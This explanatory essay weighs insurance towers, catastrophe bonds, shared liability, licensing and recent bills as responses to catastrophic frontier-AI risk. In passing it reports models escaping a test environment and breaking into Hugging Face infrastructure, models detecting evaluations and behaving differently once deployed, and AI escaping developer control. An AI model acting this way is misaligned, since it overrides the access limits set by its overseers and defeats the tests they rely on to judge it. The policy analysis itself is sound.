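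Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover to businesses that use AI agents, if the insurers share data and agree on safety standards. For AI catastrophes, they expect limited private cover for losses up to about $50 billion and almost none for larger losses.

### Compulsory insurance

A compulsory insurance scheme would bar a frontier developer from operating without a policy of a certain size. An insurer would test the developer's models, audit its safeguards, and then set a premium and conditions. Cyber insurers already do something similar when they refuse customers whose employees log in with only a password. If a court later held the developer liable for a disaster, the insurer would pay the victims up to the policy's limit, and the developer would owe the rest.

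Whether this makes the developer more careful depends on what the insurer can see. Take a developer with assets *y* and a policy that pays the first *k* of any loss, and suppose that a disaster would cost more than both together. If the insurer can observe the developer's precautions and charges the average cost of its claims, the premium is *p(x)k*. The developer then minimises

*x + p(x)(y + k)*

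and takes as much care as an uninsured company with *k* more in assets. If the insurer cannot observe the precautions, the premium is the same whatever the developer does. The developer then minimises *x + p(x)y*, as it would without insurance.

A common objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else pays. In this model, the hazard applies to smaller accidents. A developer with a $20 billion policy and an insurer that can't see its precautions loses nothing in a $10 billion accident but still loses everything in a $5 trillion one. Insurers limit the problem by making customers pay the first part of each claim. They can also refuse to pay customers who broke the policy's terms, but after a catastrophe, this would also deprive victims of compensation.

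Trout puts the ceiling for commercial cover at $20 billion. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion, and some companies hold several. For a company with Anthropic's June balance, that much cover would raise the amount at stake by 15 percent, from $131.7 billion to $151.7 billion. For a start-up with $2 billion, it would raise the amount elevenfold, to $22 billion. Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that insurance would do little about it at the richest companies. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

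Trout thinks insurance is more promising as a remedy for other problems. Developers are racing each other to market, and they spend too little on safety research because rivals can copy the results. They also share a reputation, so one company's carelessness could turn the public against all of them. An insurer that covers the whole industry gains nothing when one customer beats another, and research that prevents accidents saves it money on every customer.

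Trout argues that insurers are most likely to play this role when they specialise in one industry and cover a few large customers against rare, very large accidents. Strict liability also helps, because under negligence an insurer can save money by helping a customer look careful. The insurer may even prefer low safety standards if it covers the whole industry, since courts tend to judge each company against what the others do.

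Trout therefore opposes a law that would make AI businesses in general buy around $100 million of broad cover. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would buy from captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and are unlikely to challenge it. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover, with limits of about $2 billion or more for specific catastrophes, and would forbid captives. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, the government would encourage developers to set up their own insurer. If they failed, it would force insurance companies to form a joint pool, which would charge developers more.

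The required two billion dollars is about 1.5 percent of what Anthropic held in June 2026. For a company of that size, the requirement would add almost nothing to what victims could collect, so it would be worth having only if the inspections work.

The inspectors would have to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened. Trout looked at how insurers had priced other catastrophes. They did fairly well with cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, which they had thought about in advance, but badly with the September 11 attacks and business closures during the coronavirus pandemic, which they hadn't. Trout concludes that even a very uncertain estimate is much better than overlooking a risk, and suggests that the law require AI insurers to search regularly for new threats.

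### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry already has a shared fund for accident victims. Congress added it in 1975 to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which had encouraged private investment in reactors by capping their owners' liability. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the commission's account of the second layer of coverage.

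| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under a policy for each reactor site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | about $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | about $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief | no fixed amount |

The fixed amounts add up to about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident uses up the first, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, the industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year, and victims could wait more than six years for the full $15 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says the arrangement ensures quick compensation,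 but that seems true only of smaller accidents. The paper also points out that capping liability does not limit the damage a meltdown could do.

No accident has exhausted the first layer, not even the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the later layers remain untested.

The Three Mile Island accident changed how the nuclear industry policed itself. Reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the owners' own losses. The insurer is a mutual, so its customers own it and get back any surplus. They must belong to the institute to buy a policy, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Serious incidents have become much rarer since,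 though this is partly due to federal regulators.

Trout finds that most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. Members know their industry, put pressure on each other, and share the savings when accidents fall. An ordinary insurer with nuclear engineers on staff now inspects American reactors too, but it already provided their owners' liability cover when the Three Mile Island accident happened. A single accident is weak evidence that a mutual would have done better.

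In an AI mutual, developers would pay premiums in advance, lend engineers to the insurer and accept its inspections. Trout and colleagues think such a mutual is needed because ordinary insurers could not supply most of the cover. Reactor owners in the nuclear mutual wanted to protect their own expensive plants, whereas AI developers would mostly be insuring harm to strangers. Developers would have a financial reason to care about that harm only if the law held them liable for it.

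### Making rivals pay

The second layer of the Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor owner pay for one owner's accident. Friedman proposes a similar rule for AI, called shared residual liability, in which rivals jointly pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. Friedman based it on the state funds that pay an insurance company's customers when the company fails.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes $300 billion of harm. It pays everything it has, and its rivals owe the other $200 billion, divided according to how risky each of them is. A rival with half of the rivals' combined risk would owe $100 billion. If the disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening, that rival's expected cost would be $1 billion, and persuading the first developer to halve the risk would save it $500 million in expected costs.

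The developer that causes the disaster still loses everything, so the rule gives it no new reason to be careless. In exceptional cases, Friedman would consider starting the payments before the developer goes bankrupt, because a less scrupulous owner could acquire a bankrupt company's technology and staff. Starting early would bring back some moral hazard, which Friedman would reduce by making the developer repay its rivals over time.

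Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These reflect a developer's size better than its caution, so a large developer that tested thoroughly could owe more than a small, reckless one. Inspection results would be a fairer basis, but using them would require inspectors.

Rival developers may not be able to cooperate, because they guard their technical secrets from each other and competition law restricts what they can agree on. Friedman replies that developers understand the technology better than any regulator does, and proposes adding an exemption from competition law to the statute.

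The nuclear industry's record is less encouraging. Reactor owners shared liability from 1975, but Trout notes that they set up no effective system for policing each other until after Three Mile Island, when they also started paying premiums in advance. The threat of a future bill had not been enough to make them do so earlier. A mutual insurer for AI developers might do better, because its inspectors could examine each developer without revealing that developer's secrets to the others.

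### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds raise the money before anything goes wrong. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. A developer would set up a separate company that sells, say, $100 million of bonds to hedge funds and keeps the money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest every year. If a catastrophe of a type defined in the contract occurred, the $100 million would help pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bonds expired.

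The contract has to define what counts as a catastrophe. Paying only after a court awards damages makes the definition accurate, but victims may wait years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the event might not be a real catastrophe. Paying when AI losses across the whole industry pass a certain total avoids arguments about who was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

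The proposal would also tie the interest rate to an independent safety score, so safer developers would pay less. Its price estimate assumes a 2 percent chance each year that investors lose their money. Because investors want much more than their average loss when a risk is new, the developer would pay that 2 percent plus another four to six times as much, or 10 to 14 percent a year. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. The market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

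At those prices, a developer would pay five to seven times the average loss. A company with more than $100 billion in cash has little reason to do that voluntarily, so a large market would probably need a legal requirement. An AI disaster would also be likely to lower technology share prices, costing investors money on their shares at the same time as they lost their bonds. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against those shares. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful about how much the bonds could do. Such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and investors know far less about frontier models than the developers do. Someone would still have to audit the developers before investors could set a sensible price.

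### A tower of cover for AI

Insurers call a stack of policies a tower when each policy starts paying where the one below it stops. Trout and colleagues sketch a tower for AI catastrophes that combines private insurance, a mutual, catastrophe bonds, shared residual liability and the state, but they don't give dollar amounts for each layer. The table applies generous figures to a $1 trillion loss: $20 billion from commercial insurance (Trout's ceiling), $2 billion from the mutual (the minimum) and $5 billion from bonds (the top estimate). It then adds the developer's own money, using Anthropic's June balance, and $20 billion each from Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, an amount Trout thought they could clearly survive paying.

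| Layer | Pays | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | $20 billion | $980 billion |
| Industry mutual | $2 billion | $978 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | $5 billion | $973 billion |
| The developer's own money | $131.7 billion | $841.3 billion |
| Four rivals | $80 billion | $761.3 billion |
| The state | whatever it has promised | depends on the promise |

About 76 percent of the loss remains unpaid before the state contributes. The first three layers together cover less than 3 percent. If commercial insurance and bonds each provided only $500 million, which is closer to what the market might offer at first, the unpaid amount would rise to $785.3 billion. A larger mutual would help less than it seems to, because its money would come from the same developers that pay in the later layers.

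The amount that rivals must pay matters much more. If the law set no limit, the four could cover the whole loss by paying about $210 billion each. They might be able to afford it, but much of their wealth is in data centres and other property that they could not sell quickly, so an accident at one developer could cripple several others.

The state could promise in advance to pay some or all of the rest. In return, it could charge developers premiums and require them to meet security standards. Trout and colleagues argue that the public already bears this risk, because no government can credibly refuse to help after a disaster. After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements. This grounded flights and halted construction projects, and the federal government had to intervene.

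A promise of public money could make developers less careful. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. The Price-Anderson system, by contrast, has earned the government a modest net income. Developers may also expect a rescue without any formal promise, because the US government increasingly treats AI as vital to the economy and national security. Trout found little sign of such a rescue after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, and thinks the government might respond to an AI disaster with harsh regulation instead.

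Trout would have the government charge premiums that reflect each developer's risk. For the earlier model with a 2 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $100 billion. The $2 billion of extra testing that halved the risk would cut that premium by $50 billion, so the developer would buy the tests. The developer would then release the model only if it was worth the remaining $50 billion premium.

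Because the developer pays before the release, this works even for catastrophes that come without a near miss, where Weil's punitive damages fail. But officials would have to guess at the risk, just as Weil's juries would. If they put the chance of disaster at 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, the premium would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary results from classified tests of frontier models, which might narrow the range of estimates.

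Even if every layer of insurance paid in full, the money could not restore a life. Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against human extinction, but they argue that covering related, smaller disasters may help prevent it. That seems plausible for a model that escapes its developer's control, because the precautions against a small escape and a large one are probably similar. It is less plausible for criminal misuse, which Trout and colleagues expect insurers will always struggle to price or control. Insurers would therefore be poorly placed to prevent someone from using a model to start a pandemic.

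## The case for prevention by law

Liability and insurance both let a developer create a danger first and pay for the harm afterwards. Supporters of prevention think that is the wrong order for deaths and other losses that money can't repair. They want a company that might cause such losses to get permission first from a public body that can refuse.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought a state should do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud, but some of his arguments support prevention by law. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why a society should forbid people to injure others instead of letting them do it and pay full compensation. One of his answers was that people would be afraid. Someone who knows that a stranger may break his arm tomorrow will be afraid today, even if he knows the stranger will pay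 him fairly for it. If the stranger breaks somebody else's arm instead, the person who was afraid gets nothing for his fear. Nozick also noted that a rule allowing injuries only with full compensation would in effect forbid any injury that nobody can compensate.

Risk is harder, because almost everything people do puts someone else in slight danger. Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: banning it, allowing it if the actor pays whoever gets hurt, and allowing it if the actor pays everyone put in danger. The third would at least get money to people before a catastrophe killed them. At the official value of a life, the one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in Weil's example would cost a developer $14.20 per person, or $114 billion in total, which Anthropic could have paid from its June balance. At a one-in-ten chance, the developer would owe $1.42 million per person, or more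 than $11 quadrillion in total, roughly a hundred times what the world produces in a year. Even if a developer could pay that, few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of dying for $1.42 million.

Nozick argued that a society that bans a risky act may have to compensate the people it restricts. His example was a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive for their own safety, they owe him compensation for the disadvantage. They owe nothing to someone they forbid to play Russian roulette on a stranger, because that is not an ordinary and important part of anyone's life. Frontier AI has something in common with both cases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects it to bring great benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, so a ban would also harm people.

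The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a test for such cases in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. If that right were absolute, nobody could drive or heat a house, so he allows a risk when it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A pedestrian, for example, accepts the risk from other people's cars because she also gets buses, deliveries and ambulances. A total benefit greater than the total danger is not enough to justify a risk, because the benefit may go to somebody else.

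Hansson's test is more demanding than Weil's approach, which lets a developer take any risk it is willing to pay for. A developer could still pass it if the people it endangered shared in the benefits. But the developer is a poor judge of whether they do, and it can't ask 8 billion people. Supporters of prevention therefore want governments to decide. This is imperfect consent, since American voters would in effect decide for everyone else.

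Some of the people who build frontier models also object to the risk. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that OpenAI's staff did not understand what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff did but were locked in a race.

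Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that senior employees are the most worried. In his view, companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

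Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is careless. The moral argument applies even to a careful company, because one that believes Hubinger's estimate still exposes billions of people to a risk they never accepted.

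### When safety rules work better than lawsuits

The economic argument comes from Shavell, who also wrote the standard analysis of judgment-proof companies. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compared lawsuits with rules that a company must follow before anyone gets hurt. He concluded that the choice depends on four conditions:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the danger
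- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether the victims would actually sue
- which system costs less to run

Companies usually know more than regulators about the risks they create, which favours liability over regulation. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use everything it knows to avoid them, while a regulator that knows less will demand too much care or too little. Frontier developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, but they don't know how likely those models are to escape human control. Each developer also sees mainly its own results, whereas a regulator could compare results from all of them.

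**Ability to pay** is a reason to prefer rules to liability for the largest harms. The threat of a $5 trillion judgment does little to deter a company that could pay less than 3 percent of it, but the same company can obey an order to run a test for only the price of the test. This reason doesn't apply to an accident that killed 100 people, because Anthropic could pay those damages in full.

**The chance of a lawsuit** is low when harm is spread thinly, appears years later or has several possible causes. Many AI harms are like this, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Other harms are easier to trace. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly. If it hadn't, finding the culprit might have been much harder.

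Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit every company. But frontier AI has unusually few companies to inspect, with roughly five frontier labs in mid-2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An agency that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points.

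For catastrophes, then, the last three conditions favour safety rules and only knowledge clearly favours liability. Shavell thought societies could use both. Rules can set a minimum for companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause, while liability gives other companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

### Why a developer might not want to know

Ramakrishnan thinks liability can make the knowledge problem worse, because a developer that expects lawsuits has less reason to investigate what its models have done or to tell anyone.

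Suppose a model has caused $100 million of harm in scattered cases, and victims can trace only a tenth of it to the developer, which therefore pays $10 million. An internal study would reveal the pattern and let the developer prevent another $200 million of harm. But the victims' lawyers might obtain the study and use it to collect the whole $100 million, which would cost the developer an extra $90 million. Preventing the future harm would save the developer only $20 million, because victims would have traced only a tenth of that harm too. A developer that considered only its own finances would not do the study, even though it would prevent $200 million of harm.

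Ramakrishnan thinks any form of liability has some of this effect, but that negligence is worse in one respect and strict liability in another. A study that predicts a danger can help prove negligence by showing that the developer knew about it. Under strict liability, the developer's knowledge doesn't matter, but evidence that its model caused the harm costs the developer more.

All industries have this problem, but it is worse in AI because the companies that would be investigating themselves employ most of the people who could do the work, and because some of the gravest dangers are still poorly understood. Ramakrishnan considers getting better information about these dangers plausibly the most urgent task of AI governance.

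He describes another perverse effect, which economists call gambling for resurrection. It arises after a disaster but before the court has ruled. A developer might have $100 billion and expect to lose a $150 billion case. If it continues cautiously, its shareholders will lose everything. If it rushes out a new model with a 10 percent chance of earning $200 billion, they might keep a solvent company, and a second disaster would cost them nothing more.

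Legislatures could weaken these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to look for the harm it caused, or that never hired competent, independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough and wants the law to make developers investigate before anyone gets hurt. In a 2024 newspaper article, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

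### The laws so far

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that deal directly with frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, concerns catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The EU AI Act covers many uses of AI, and the table gives only its rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

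| Law | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety protocol and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
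| EU AI Act | Test models; assess and reduce the largest risks; protect models from theft; report serious incidents | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. In California, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, fails to follow its own framework or makes a prohibited statement (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The developer largely decides how strict that framework is.

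The American fines are tiny. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1 million in California, or 0.02 percent of revenue, and $150 million in the EU. At full capacity, Anthropic's computing arrangements with SpaceX would cost $1 million about every 14 minutes. Amendments reduced SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On a $1 billion training run, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

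The same amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This excludes some of the near misses that a regulator could learn most from. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and contrasts this with doubts about whether American state laws are equipped for such events.

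### Licences, stop orders and prison

A fine has the same weakness as a damages award, since a company can't pay more than it has. A licence avoids this because the developer must show that a model is safe enough and can't go ahead until the regulator approves. American law already requires this for nuclear reactors and new drugs.

Weaker proposals allow release by default. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release. But the centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

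A stop order leaves developers free to work until the government intervenes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* defines such a risk as one that is "present or impending". That definition would fit a model that was already attacking a power grid, but it is a poor fit for a model whose dangers nobody has measured. The case for prevention there is that the government should act before the danger is obvious.

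A stop order is also useless if the developer can't stop the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan bill from July, would make developers maintain ways to suspend their systems or shut them down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, with a permanent ban on developing superintelligence.

Punishing executives works differently from punishing a company, because executives can go to prison. An executive might risk bankrupting the company but not risk her own imprisonment. Ramakrishnan suggests making officers and directors personally liable if their company wrongfully causes a catastrophe and had not employed independent investigators. They might also be liable if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that could have prevented the catastrophe.

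Anthropic's founders could pay for little of the damage, because their shares in the company would lose most of their value in the same disaster. The main effect of personal liability would be to frighten executives into taking more care, but that fear could give them another reason not to look for problems. The threat of a stop order has the same drawback, so a regulator that uses either needs its own way to find out what is happening inside the company.

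### Amodei's plan

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed federal legislation that would provide one. Amodei's outline has five parts, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists in detail in an otherwise hostile article:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
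- Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models and audit safeguards. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models. This is meant to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.
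- An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability and block models that reached a level without meeting them, even if they posed no imminent danger.

This would give the government wider powers than either the stop orders in the FRONTIER Act or a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress by September. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the draft would have required the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, with support from an independent evaluator.

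Amodei would also keep developers liable for negligence, though not under the strict liability that Weil wants, and obeying the new law would not protect them from negligence suits. He would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that the assessments and audits would constrain companies. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own. A company could do the same with a risk report, satisfying the law without changing its behaviour. Mowshowitz also says that evaluators now working inside AI companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

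Amodei rejects a pause or a ban, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They disagree about whether a developer could eventually show that such a model was safe, and licensing makes sense only if one could. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an honest regulator would have to refuse a license, and licensing would have the same effect as a ban until someone found a method.

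### What regulators can find out

A regulator that can't judge a model may approve a dangerous one or block a harmless one. Ramakrishnan writes that developers know far more than regulators, courts and even academic experts. Former employees of the developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and some of them probably still own shares in their former employers. These organisations also depend on the developers for access to models, so they have a strong reason not to offend the developers.

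The law could fix the access problem by requiring companies to let evaluators in. Evaluators inside a company could also see evidence that no outsider would know to ask for, without having to understand the technology better than its engineers do. The evaluators' ties to the industry are harder to deal with. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few developers, a government-run assessment might be both faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The government would still have to recruit the experts.

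Better access may not make the tests reliable. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it. A model could therefore behave well in the government's test but differently afterwards, and official approval might then make people too confident. This weakens any rule based only on passing tests, but matters less for rules about how securely a company stores a model or how long it waits before using it to build the next one.

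### Slow laws and fast models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws by early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which could help, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coldly.

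A law can also become outdated after it passes. Several laws define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more dangerous over time. Amodei proposes that Congress create the powers and let an agency set the thresholds, based on what models can do. The agency could also lengthen the waiting period without a new vote. This would make the rules faster to change, but it would give a lot of discretion to officials who may know less than the companies they supervise.

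American rules would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air notes that in November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a model that ranked only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei replies that export controls can slow China down and that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The small gap on that index makes the lead look less secure than he suggests. But liability has the same problem, because American victims would struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

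### Rules that suit the largest companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that compliance is a fixed cost, which a large lab with one family of models can absorb but which would overwhelm the many small companies that make custom models.

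An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and 40 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Exempting small companies would fix this, and the FRONTIER Act largely exempts them. According to amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need ongoing assessment by a licensed organisation. In the same article, amuseonx worries that too few organisations would qualify as assessors, so a growing company could run out of money while waiting for an assessment.

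Amodei says that his proposals apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. His critics reply that Anthropic's draft legislation set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York, according to Hot Air. That would cover more companies, though the EU uses the same threshold to presume that a model poses the largest risks. Exemptions also carry risks, because smaller models can be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

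In September, Sacks had made a different argument, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He added that they already faced massive product liability if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. If they are a duopoly, rules limited to the frontier would fall mainly on them, which makes capture a less likely motive, though the rules could still stop a third company from catching up.

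His point about liability holds for a cyberattack whose damage the two companies could pay for. For a larger attack, the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to slow down, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei therefore wants a law, which he writes is the only way to make every company comply.

Sacks also complained that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to police Anthropic's competitors. Ramakrishnan has a similar concern about testers generally, and notes that several METR employees used to work for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Government evaluators who own no shares in any developer would answer much of this objection. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, favours mandatory government review of the most advanced models, while OpenAI's lobbyists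 have backed provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private assessors.

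## The case for limiting liability

Higher damages, compulsory insurance and licences would all make AI more expensive to build. Opponents of heavier liability think this would hurt the public, because a developer that fears lawsuits holds back useful products along with dangerous ones. Some opponents would keep ordinary negligence law and add nothing stricter. Others want Congress or the states to protect developers from certain lawsuits altogether.

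### The criminal and the toolmaker

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into someone's crypto wallet and steal the money. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim. He thinks virtually every court would reject that outcome. Courts don't even make car dealers check that their customers have driving licences, although some of those customers will predictably cause crashes.

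In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, the computer scientist Andrew Ng went further and argued that liability should attach only to products built for particular customers' needs, not to the underlying models. A company that turned a model into a medical adviser would be liable for the advice, but the company that trained the model would not.

The versatility of these models supports the argument. The maker of software that reads X-rays can list most of the ways it might go wrong, but the maker of a model that writes code, drafts letters and plans experiments can't. Insurers struggle to price dangers that nobody can list. California's Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 2012 when it refused to hold a manufacturer liable for dangers in other companies' products that customers used alongside its own.

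But the comparison with a tool is weaker for models that a developer runs on its own computers. A hardware shop cannot see or control how a crowbar is used after the customer leaves. The developer can refuse a request or close an account, so it has more control over misuse than most toolmakers do.

### Benefits that go to other people

A developer captures only part of the value its AI creates. If a chatbot helps a doctor recognise a rare disease, the patient may gain decades of life and the developer may earn a few cents. Economists call the value that goes to others a positive externality, the counterpart of the risks to strangers that Weil wants developers to pay for.

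Let *B* be what a model is worth to everyone, *R* the revenue the developer collects, *C* the cost of building the model and *H* the harm it will cause on average. Releasing the model benefits society if

*B > C + H*

but a developer that has to pay for all the harm makes a profit only if

*R > C + H*

Since *R* is usually smaller than *B*, strict liability will keep some worthwhile models off the market. The table compares two hypothetical models that look the same in their developers' accounts.

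| | Diagnosis model | Voice-cloning model |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to everyone (*B*) | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Developer's revenue (*R*) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of building it (*C*) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected harm (*H*) | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Society's gain or loss | +$6 billion | –$1.5 billion |
| Developer's result under strict liability | –$2 billion | –$2 billion |
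| Developer's result with no liability | +$1 billion | +$1 billion |
| Developer's result under negligence, if juries judge the release correctly | +$1 billion | –$2 billion |

Strict liability prevents the release of both models, including the one that would do a great deal of good, while a complete shield from liability allows both to be released. The shield is worth $3 billion to each developer because its value depends on the harm the model does, not the benefit. Negligence gives the right result for both models, as long as juries can tell a justified release from an unjustified one. Ramakrishnan therefore uses the argument to defend negligence, and rejects as indefensible the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse.

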